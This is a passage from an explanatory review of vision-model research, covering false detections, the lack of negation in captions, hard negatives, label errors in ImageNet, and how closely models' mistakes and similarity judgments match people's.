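| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

The network learned to be unsure about noise, and largely about house numbers, without losing accuracy on its own ten categories. It stayed just as confident about photographs of objects and rooms outside those categories. A similar network for handwritten digits became much less confident about pictures of clothes (from 65% to 24% with the stricter method) but only slightly less about handwritten letters (82% to 75%). An "other" category seems to cover whatever resembles its examples. Noise is easy to produce in any amount,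 but training on it does little to prepare a network for objects that resemble something else, such as a socket that looks like a face.

### What captions leave out

Vision-language models have no fixed list of labels, but they learn from captions, which mostly describe what is in the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that nobody has a reason to write "there are no parrots" under a photograph of a dog and a cat. They searched training sets for negation words, then read a sample of the matches because many had nothing to do with the picture. They estimate that about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B say what the picture doesn't show, compared with 3.2% that contain the word "black".

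CLIP gets some negative evidence because training moves each picture away from the captions of other pictures, but most of those captions describe unrelated things. Learning that a socket is not a sailing boat doesn't help a model tell a socket from a face. People who post a picture of a socket because it looks surprised are also more likely to write that it has a face than that it doesn't. Shortcuts survive in a similar way, because more photographs of horses from the same source bring more source tags.

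Kamath and colleagues tested how models handle "not" using 800 cropped photographs, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of which was true. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but CLIP-style models of five sizes were right only 12% to 13% of the time. A model that ignores "not" does worse than guessing here because the three false captions name things that are true of the object. Across 32 models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-text pairs, more data and computation barely helped. Among larger models from 2024, GPT-4o was right 22% of the time and o1 was right 65% of the time. People made no mistakes.

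Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found the same weakness with longer descriptions. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when that description named only things that were present, and 3% of the time when it stated only that something was absent. Versions with 86 million to 632 million parameters did about equally badly, but further training on millions of artificial captions with negations helped, by 28% according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its introduction.

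Understanding "not" in a sentence is a different skill from noticing that something is missing from an image, so a model could fail these tests and still never report a parrot by mistake. But the results suggest that CLIP gains little even from the few captions that do mention an absence. They may also explain why "not a face" was such a poor description of "other".

Asking people to mention absences is an easy way to get them into captions. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 2 of the 100 captions included a statement about what was absent or untrue. When the researchers asked for such statements, 52 did. They didn't train a model on such captions, so it is still a guess that they would help with false labels.

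The web already has many pictures that could correct a model. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched for ones in which models report objects that aren't there. For each of 380 kinds of object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes likely to mislead. In a second version of the search, an image generator adjusted its pictures until a vision-language model answered "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate detector found no leopard. The researchers then searched billions of web images for real photographs similar to the descriptions or generated pictures, and kept those where the model answered "yes" but the detector did not find the object. Finally, they looked for more pictures like these to check that each error was part of a pattern.

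Three models gave about 950,000 such false answers, in more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures. PaliGemma identified a leopard in photographs of beads, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT identified dams in photographs of natural waterfalls. Many of the pictures also caused errors in other models. Some of the answers may be correct, because the detector can miss an object, though the researchers set its threshold very low to avoid this. Further training on the pictures that caused errors made PaliGemma more accurate on them. A larger collection of web pictures would also contain more beads, but hardly anyone would have written in the caption that there was no leopard.

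### Training on near misses

A hard negative supplies the missing correction by pairing a misleading image with a label marking the object as absent. In an early use of this idea, Viola and Jones trained the later stages of their face detector on the mistakes of the earlier ones. The label matters, because training RetinaFace on animal faces labeled as faces made it detect more faces in objects.

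Meta's SAM 3 makes it possible to measure how much hard negatives help. The system takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines everything in a picture that matches (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). Its hard negatives are phrases for things that aren't in the picture but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 drew an outline anyway. A language model proposes the phrases, and people or other models check that the things are absent. In the main training set, 88.5% of the picture-phrase pairs are negative.

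SAM 3 also has a separate test of whether the thing is present at all. A detector normally has to decide this again for every candidate region, with little view of the rest of the picture. SAM 3 splits the decision in two:

final score = score for the region, assuming the thing is present × score for presence in the whole picture

If the phrase is "human face" and the picture shows a kitchen wall with a socket, the socket might score 0.8 as the best match for a face in the picture. If the presence score is 0.1, multiplying the two scores gives 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.5. A close-up of a very face-like socket could still raise the presence score enough to cause a false detection.

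Carion and colleagues measured presence and outlines separately. The presence measure runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the system is always right about whether the thing is there and 0 means it does no better than chance. The outline measure is an F₁ score for phrases that match something.

| Comparison | Version | Presence | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives per picture | None | 0.44 | 62.4 |
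| | 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| | 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |
| Presence score | Without | 0.77 | 65.4 |
| | With | 0.82 | 63.4 |
| Checks by other models | SAM 3 alone | 0.82 | 65.9 |
| | Presence checked | 0.86 | 70.8 |
| | Outlines checked too | 0.87 | 71.1 |
| People | | 0.94 | 77.0 |

Hard negatives raise the presence figure from 0.44 to 0.68 and leave the outlines unchanged. Most of the benefit comes from the first five hard negatives per picture. If half of the phrases matched something and errors were equally common for phrases that did and didn't match, the model would be right 72% of the time at 0.44 and 84% at 0.68. The versions come from training runs of different lengths, so their figures are comparable only within a single comparison.

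The separate presence score had a much smaller effect and slightly worsened the outlines. Replacing it with the output of another model, trained to check whether SAM 3 had missed anything, helped more. With both checks, the system closed nearly half the gap between SAM 3 and people on the combined measure.

More data also helped, as long as it included hard negatives. Going from 1% to 100% of the main training set raised the presence figure from 0.57 to 0.71. Adding five hard negatives per picture raised it more, though the comparison is rough. All these figures are averages over many kinds of phrase, so they don't show how SAM 3 would treat statues or objects with illusory faces.

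### Rare things

A classifier that has barely learned what a wormsnake looks like will probably label it as a more common snake. More data should fix this kind of error, and Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much is needed in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, then counted how often each one appeared in the training data of CLIP-style models and image generators. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging program also found the concept in the image.

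Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pairs)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If b were 10 points and a model recognised a bird 30% of the time after 100 examples, it would need 1,000 examples to reach 40%, 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The straight line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

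Common things might have more training pictures that resemble the test pictures. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell, but its relation with frequency remained. The relation also held for models trained entirely on artificial pictures and captions.

Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every dataset. The same concepts also tended to be common in each dataset, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, although people had collected the datasets in different ways. Another web crawl is therefore likely to have the same gaps. When Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of that drop may come from the choice of concepts, since a tropical kingbird is hard to tell from its relatives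 however many examples there are. The gap narrowed among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

Later work is a little more encouraging. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) finds that how often two objects each appear in the pretraining data predicts how well CLIP recognises them together. A model may therefore not need many examples of each combination, which would take far more data than examples of each object.

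The balance of the data matters as well as its amount. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes training a model on the rare parts of LAION-400M more often and the common parts less often. The model did better on rare concepts than one that had seen twice as many samples, and lost almost nothing on common ones. The paper also notes that some very common categories have low accuracy, so rarity can't be the only thing that makes a category hard.

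### When the label is at fault

Whether "gun" is a false label for a toy gun depends on a rule that people chose. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, often faced this question when relabelling all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They gave each toy or drawing the label of the thing it represents and marked it as a "rendition". Under this rule, a network must answer "gun" for the toy to be correct. All ten models they tested scored 1 to 10 points lower on renditions than on other pictures with a single label.

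Open Images, a large collection from Google, flags boxes that contain drawings or other depictions. COCO has a separate category for teddy bears, but it doesn't mark whether a person is real or on a poster. An annotator either drew a "person" box around the poster or left it as background, and a detector learns from that choice.

If annotators follow different rules, a network can learn both. Carion and colleagues explain that when half of the training examples for a phrase follow one reading and half another, a network minimizes its penalty by giving each a confidence of 50%. They added a part to SAM 3 that learns two readings separately and then picks one, which reduced overlapping outlines by 15%, but it has no information about which reading a particular user wants. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Random errors matter less as a dataset grows because they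 tend to cancel out, but a consistent rule becomes easier to learn.

Many ImageNet labels are wrong under any labelling rule. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels were incorrect. In 1,886 pictures (3.8%), they found nothing from the list of 1,000 categories, so a closed-set classifier could not have labelled them correctly. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which reports their group's earlier, partial relabelling, put this share at about 5%. A third of the pictures show things from more than one category. The original label often reflects the search term that found the picture, not the most prominent object.

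The new labels make it possible to estimate how many apparent mistakes were the label's fault. These are the error rates on the pictures that do show something from the list:

| Model | Wrong by original labels | Wrong by new labels | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 22.4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 29.1% | 23.0% | 21% |
| SigLIP 2 | 14.2% | 11.6% | 18% |
| EVA-02 | 8.7% | 8.6% | 1% |

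For the first three models, about a fifth of the mistakes disappear under the new scoring. That share may be too high, because the scoring accepts any correct label when a picture has several, and the annotators could see suggestions from other models. EVA-02 gains almost nothing, perhaps because it trained on ImageNet's own labels and learned some of their quirks.

A fifth is much less than the half estimated for SigLIP 2 from a cleaned test set, probably because of the pictures that a cleaned set leaves out. On pictures where the old and new labels agree, SigLIP 2 is wrong about 7% of the time, as it was on the cleaned set. On the 4,150 pictures that show a listed object but had the wrong label, it matches the new label only 41% of the time. Wrong labels are common on pictures that are hard for everyone, so removing the mislabeled pictures also removes many of the model's real mistakes.

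Test sets made from pictures that models fail on have an even larger share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels and a network names the true object 95% of the time. It will disagree with about 48 of the 950 correct labels and with nearly all of the 50 wrong ones. About half of the labels in a "hard" test set built from these failures will therefore be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of 10,980 difficult pictures, and estimated that 36% of its labels are wrong, or 44% after allowing for errors that the automatic judges missed.

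ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two of the tests on which newer models have improved most, also have some false labels. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. For ImageNet pictures in the categories that ImageNet-A uses, the shared answer was wrong 2.6% of the time, judged by the new labels. On ImageNet-A itself, it disagreed with the label 14.8% of the time. The researchers treat the difference as a lower bound on the rate of false labels among the ImageNet-A pictures on which the models agreed. That assumes the two models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful because ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen for having fooled a network.

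## Do people and models fail on the same images?

A person and a model can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different pictures. The invented collar classifier and a person, for example, each got 98 of 100 photographs right but had no mistakes in common. Researchers test how closely real models resemble people by giving both the same pictures and comparing their mistakes picture by picture.

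### Agreement beyond chance

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), an older statistic for how well two judges agree, to a simple record of whether each observer was right or wrong about each picture. The observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree by chance, because each is right most of the time, so kappa measures only the agreement beyond that:

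κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person names 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a model names 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong about 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 0.74. Now suppose they are actually both right on 75 pictures and both wrong on 5. Observed agreement is 0.80, which gives

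κ = (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 ÷ 0.26 = 0.23

Five of the model's ten mistakes are on pictures the person also got wrong, compared with the two expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts. The collar classifier and the person agreed on 96 of 100 photographs, but their kappa is −0.02.

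In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa more intuitively, by supposing that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some of the pictures and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa is the share of results the model copies. If their accuracies differ, kappa must be corrected to give that share, which is about 19% in the example above.

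Kappa has a weakness that matters more as models improve. The model in the example makes only ten mistakes, so it can't share all 20 of the person's. Even if it failed only on pictures that the person also got wrong, kappa would be 0.62. For a person who is right 80% of the time, these are the highest values possible:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
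| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Kappa is undefined if neither observer makes a mistake, because the formula divides by zero. A low kappa is good evidence that the observers make different mistakes only when their accuracies are fairly close. Klein and colleagues advise using images on which accuracy is around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

### Distorted pictures at a glance

People rarely misname ordinary photographs, so researchers make the pictures harder. The model-vs-human benchmark, which Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021, has 17 experiments with ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Twelve of the experiments distort the photographs, for example with noise or reduced contrast, mostly at several strengths. The other five use sketches, outlines, silhouettes and repainted pictures, including some that mix shape and texture to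 measure shape bias.

People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise intended to interrupt further processing in the brain. They then chose one of the 16 categories. To score a model, researchers calculate its kappa with each person at each strength of distortion, then average the results. The same calculation between pairs of people gives 0.43, so people are far from making all the same mistakes as one another. Researchers usually use this figure as the standard for models.

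Klein and colleagues recalculated the scores of the benchmark's original 52 networks with margins of error. They confirmed that people agree with each other more than with the networks, but every network's margin overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a wider benchmark that uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have been the second best. With 400 pictures, the margin around a single kappa spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 pictures.

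### Blurring what the model sees

Imagen, the image generator adapted to classify pictures, for a time made the most human-like mistakes of any model on this benchmark, with a kappa of 0.31. The researchers who tested it in 2023 suggested that this might come from learning to generate images, or from the noise added to images during that training. The first possibility particularly interested vision scientists because they disagree about whether the brain recognises objects partly by predicting what it will see.

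Wolff and colleagues suspected the same simple cause as for Imagen's high shape bias, which is that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. They took an open version of CLIP, which does not generate images, and shrank or blurred its input in a similar way without retraining it.

| Observer | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
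| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring alone made OpenCLIP's mistakes much more similar to people's than Imagen's were, so this similarity doesn't require generative training. Such training may still have some effect in Imagen, which Wolff and colleagues didn't test on full-size pictures. But OpenCLIP scored higher than Imagen even when its pictures were reduced to the same size as Imagen's, which leaves little for generative training to explain.

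Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring works because it makes the model's input more like what reaches a person's visual cortex. The eye's optics blur fine detail, and the early stages of vision lose more of it, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The blur that gave the highest kappa removes roughly the detail that human vision loses at 200 milliseconds. Filtering the pictures with a measured curve of human sensitivity instead gave a kappa almost as high, at 0.365. Some of the difference between people's mistakes and the model's therefore seems to come from detail that the model could use and people could not see.

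Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. This may explain some of the gain in kappa, because a closer match in accuracy allows a higher kappa. It can't explain all of it, because Imagen's accuracy is also close to people's and its kappa is lower than the blurred OpenCLIP's. Too much blur brought kappa back down.

The researchers also had a program search for the filter that would give the highest kappa. The filter it found mostly removes fine detail, as blurring does, and gave a kappa of 0.38. That is hardly better than plain blur, even though the program tuned the filter on the test pictures.

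A model's agreement with people could reach at most 0.674 on this benchmark, well above the 0.43 between people. A model that failed only on the images most people find hard would agree with each person better than another person does, because each person also makes some mistakes that hardly anyone else makes. To reach the maximum, the model would have to be right on only 67% of the images.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

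Blur and noise are common in web photographs, so a model trained on billions of them was probably trained on some of the benchmark's distortions. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur in web photographs. For example, they rebuilt photographs from tiles of other pictures, or covered them with geometric shapes or small "stickers" cut from other photographs. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture before choosing among 16 categories. The table compares their accuracy with that of EVA-G, the most accurate model overall.

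| Distortion | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Digital glitches | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

GPT-4o, at 54.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 50.2%, fell between the average person and the best. The older ResNet-50 managed only 19.9%.

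Although the models' accuracy became more human-like, their mistakes did not. Their kappas with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the paper's appendix, or from 0 to 0.4 according to its main text, similar to those of older models on older distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed by using cues that people don't. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and the researchers think some models identify it from the little background that is still visible. If so, these models outperform people partly by using a shortcut.

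The kappas are harder to interpret than the accuracies. Only one person saw each picture, so there is no kappa between people to compare them with. The most accurate models also can't reach a high kappa with people who are right much less often. However, Li and colleagues raised the kappas by comparing each model with a single list of people's answers, covering both mild and severe distortions. Almost any two observers will do well on the mild ones and badly on the severe ones, even if they have nothing else in common.

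### Sorting distortions by human difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with the problem of mixed difficulty by regrouping the pictures in the model-vs-human benchmark. A setting of 5 for blur and a setting of 5 for noise have no common meaning, so they placed every distortion on a scale based on how much it lowers people's accuracy:

difficulty score = (average log-odds with distortion − average log-odds without) ÷ spread without

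The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and the spread is how much people's log-odds vary on undistorted pictures. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on undistorted pictures and 75% of the time on blurred ones. Their log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.10, and dividing that change by a spread of 0.5 gives a score of −3.7. Distortions with the same score are about equally hard for people, even if they look different.

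The scores fell into four groups, from pictures that are about as easy as undistorted ones to pictures on which people can only guess. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of their ranking of models, because mistakes made by guessing reveal nothing about how anyone recognises objects. The two middle groups ranked the models differently:

| Kind of model | Moderately hard pictures | Very hard pictures |
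|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | More human-like | More human-like |
| Convolutional networks | More human-like | Less human-like |
| Vision transformers | Less human-like | More human-like |

Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 build up their features from small neighbouring patches. Under heavy blur or noise, their kappa with people was close to zero. An average over all distortions would hide both this drop and how human-like the same networks are on milder distortions.

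No model in either group came near the level of agreement between people.

Kappa does not distinguish between calling a cat "dog" and calling it "truck", so Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who both failed chose the same wrong label. People often chose the same wrong label for moderately distorted pictures, which suggests that the distortion made the object look like a specific other object. Models sometimes chose that label too. When contrast was very low, however, people mostly failed on the same pictures but rarely chose the same wrong label.

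### Recent models on silhouettes

Xu and colleagues tested mostly older networks, and the newest were early vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including many versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 80 black silhouettes of objects. Ten people had already named the silhouettes for Geirhos and colleagues' study of texture. On average, each person named 72% of them correctly, and the kappa between two people was 0.489.

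Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people, but only four of those agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. All four were commercial models, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.59 (Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest). Half of the other 30 had kappas below 78% of the human figure. Some of these were about as accurate as those four, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why the four make human-like mistakes. Athreya and Malladi think differences in training are responsible, though their experiment doesn't isolate any particular difference.

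This is a tentative exception to Xu and colleagues' finding. Eighty pictures are far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human figure. Picking the top four of 45 models also favours those that happened to do well on these pictures. A kappa above 0.489 doesn't make a model more humanlike than a person, since the kappas between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and the most typical person had a kappa of 0.62 with the group.

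A silhouette leaves a model with little to use except the outline, which people rely on heavily. A model could therefore make human-like mistakes on silhouettes but quite different ones on photographs, where it can also use texture and background.

### What people miss when they can look longer

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 20 models on 960 two-choice questions about ordinary pictures. The questions came from ten existing tests and covered what was in the picture, small details, positions and relations between things. People either saw the picture for 80 milliseconds or looked for as long as they liked. Some read the question only after seeing the picture, while others also read it beforehand. The last column shows the average agreement (kappa) between one person and the majority of the others.

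| Time to look | Question shown first | Accuracy | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | No | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Thirteen of the 20 models did better than people who saw the images only briefly, but only six did better than people who knew the question and could take their time. Whether a model counts as better than people can therefore depend on how the researchers tested the people. Kang and colleagues checked the reports behind 101 such tests. Fifty-two gave no human result, and only one of the others stated a time limit.

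The most accurate model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, was right 93.5% of the time. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even under the best conditions. For the eleven strongest models that generate answers in words, 76% of these questions came from three tests that often depend on small details in large pictures, though those tests supplied only 30% of all questions. People saw the pictures at most 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so many of their mistakes on these questions may be due to how small the pictures appeared.

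The models' mistakes were more scattered. Under the best conditions, at least 85% of people correctly answered each of 518 questions. All eleven strong models also got 261 of these right. The other 257, nearly half, were each missed by at least one strong model, but only two were missed by nine or more. In Humanity's First Exam, leading models also occasionally failed questions that people find easy.

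The highest kappas between models and people were about 0.4, well below the 0.63 between people. Some of that gap is unavoidable for Gemini-3.8-Flash, because a model that is right 93.5% of the time can't have a kappa above 0.46 with a person who is right 81% of the time, even if it fails only where the person does. Counting shared mistakes directly is more informative. Gemini-3.8-Flash got about 62 questions wrong. A majority of people answered only 28 of those correctly, so more than half of its mistakes were on questions that most people also missed. That share is much larger than one would expect if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs.

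Models also differed in which people they resembled. CLIP and similar models turn the picture into numbers before they take the question into account, and the mistakes of five of these six models overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture before reading the question. Among the 14 models that process the question and picture together, the more accurate ones were closer to people who had taken their time. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy and question difficulty could explain these results for most of the CLIP-style models, but not for nine of the other 14.

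The researchers told 12 models to predict what a person would answer under each viewing condition, including after only a glimpse. This changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers, but brought them no closer to what people had said under those conditions.

Showing people an image only briefly may allow a fair comparison with a classifier, but it puts them at a disadvantage against a model that can use every pixel. The model-vs-human benchmark shows each image for 200 milliseconds, which leaves people almost no time to move their eyes. Wolff and colleagues defend short viewing times because people who look for longer make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes come from lapses of attention or clumsy responses. That would make people's mistakes less alike. In HumanVQA, however, people agreed with each other much more when they could take their time, perhaps because the questions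 were hard enough that people still got about a fifth of them wrong.

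## Do models group objects as people do?

Researchers need mistakes to measure error consistency, but they can compare how people and models judge similarity on every picture. For example, a person and a model may both label a lizard correctly, but the person may group it with dogs while the model's features place it closer to cucumbers.

### Which one doesn't belong?

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the car has in effect judged the suit and the flamingo to be the most similar pair. This method avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways.

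For *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), 12,340 people made 4.70 million such choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. Showing every possible set of three just once would take 1.06 billion choices, so a program fills the gaps by building a map of the objects. It gives each object a list of numbers, none below zero, and multiplies two lists together entry by entry to get the similarity S of two objects. Softmax then turns the three similarities into the chance that people pair objects a and b, leaving c as the odd one out:

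p = e^(S_ab) ÷ (e^(S_ab) + e^(S_ac) + e^(S_bc))

The program adjusts the numbers to make people's choices as likely as possible, while pushing most of the numbers to zero. This leaves each object with a few properties, or dimensions, which usually have an obvious name, such as "red", "round" or "animal-related". An early version of the map, in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), had 49 dimensions and could also predict how typical of its category people find an object. The map built from the full set of choices has 66, partly because some broad dimensions split into narrower ones, such as desserts instead of food.

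Here is an invented example with only three dimensions, comparing people's map with a model's features:

| Object | People (animal, green, food) | Model (animal, green, food) |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Dog | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cucumber | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |

On people's map, the lizard and the dog have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 4. The similarity is 1 for the lizard and the cucumber, and 0 for the dog and the cucumber. The formula gives a 94% chance that a person picks the cucumber as the odd one out. For the model, the lizard and the dog have a similarity of 1, while the lizard and the cucumber have 4, so the model picks the dog. Some researchers also divide each similarity by the lengths of the two lists, so that an object with large numbers doesn't seem similar to everything. That changes the model's figures to 0.45 and 0.80, but the model still picks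 the dog.

No model can match people's choices perfectly, because people disagree. One person's choice matches the most common choice of the others about 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Hebart and colleagues found that people who saw the same three objects again a little later repeated their own choice 86% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore between people, and the map is an average that may not describe any one of them well. The map also relies on a single photograph of each object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out that if the photograph showed a red apple, the map may describe green apples badly.

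### Bigger networks or different training?

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave the odd-one-out task to a wide range of vision networks. A network's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs was almost unrelated to how often it agreed with people (the correlation was 0.10), and its number of parameters didn't matter either. Agreement depended on training. Versions of ResNet-50 trained towards different goals had quite different rates of agreement, while networks of different designs trained towards the same goal had about the same rate.

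For example, some networks that learned without labels were trained both to give two altered copies of a picture similar features and to give different pictures different features. These networks agreed with people more than networks trained only to do the first, even though those did better on ImageNet. The general pattern also held in two smaller experiments, in which people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

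A network may have the right information but give it the wrong weight. In the invented example, doubling the model's "animal" and "food" numbers and halving its "green" numbers makes its list for every object match people's. The researchers looked for the best adjustment of this kind for each network, allowing it to mix features as well, and tested it on objects they had held out. Models trained on captioned pictures, and one trained on a huge private collection of labelled pictures, then agreed with people 60% to 61.5% of the time. The map made from people's own choices agreed with them 64% of the time.

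The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet the models trained on them did about equally well. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that more data alone will close the gap between models and people. Where people's choices were very consistent, these models made almost no errors even without adjustment, so most of their remaining disagreements with people must be over objects that people also disagree about. Networks trained only on ImageNet made many errors even where people agreed. Networks matched people's groupings better for food and animals than for sports equipment or objects associated with royalty.

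### Retraining on human similarity

One could train a network directly on people's similarity judgments, but even 4.7 million judgments cover only 1,854 photographs. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) therefore used the judgments to build a teacher model for training other networks. They adjusted the features of a large vision model to predict people's choices and how divided people would be. The teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time.

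The researchers then used the teacher's features to sort ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters. They drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out. Other networks, the students, learned to give the same probabilities. The penalty for a mismatch is

sum of p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. If the teacher gives 80%, 15% and 5%, and a student gives 40%, 30% and 30%, the penalty is 0.36. It is zero when they match.

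To test the student models, the researchers collected new human choices for three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the majority human choice.

| Objects in the triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different kinds | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All of one kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

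Before retraining, one common classifier did barely better than guessing when the objects were broadly different, although some networks were already excellent at telling which two pictures belonged to the same category. ImageNet training rewards a network for separating lizards from cucumbers, but not for placing lizards closer to dogs than to cucumbers. After retraining, one network placed lizards closer to other animals and farther from plants and fruit of similar colour or texture. The retrained models can score higher than people because the answer counted as correct is the one most people chose.

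Training on odd-one-out choices should improve scores on them, so the retrained models' gains on other measures are more telling. The models came closer to people's similarity ratings and arrangements of pictures. Their uncertainty was also higher where people took longer to decide. For broadly different objects, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterward.

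The networks also became better at ordinary recognition. They improved on 32 of 40 tests with a single labelled example of each category. They also performed better when the test pictures showed different varieties of a category from the training pictures, and they gained up to 9.5 percentage points on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the new triplets as the better networks did before retraining, or slightly better. Google has since released much stronger models, which may do better. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that closer agreement with people isn't always desirable, because human judgments vary between cultures and are inconsistent.

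### When "animal" includes cages

Even when a model and a person pick the same odd one out, their reasons may differ. Given photographs of a lizard on sand, a dog on sand, and a cucumber on a white plate, a person might pick the cucumber because it isn't an animal, while a model might pick it because of the plate.

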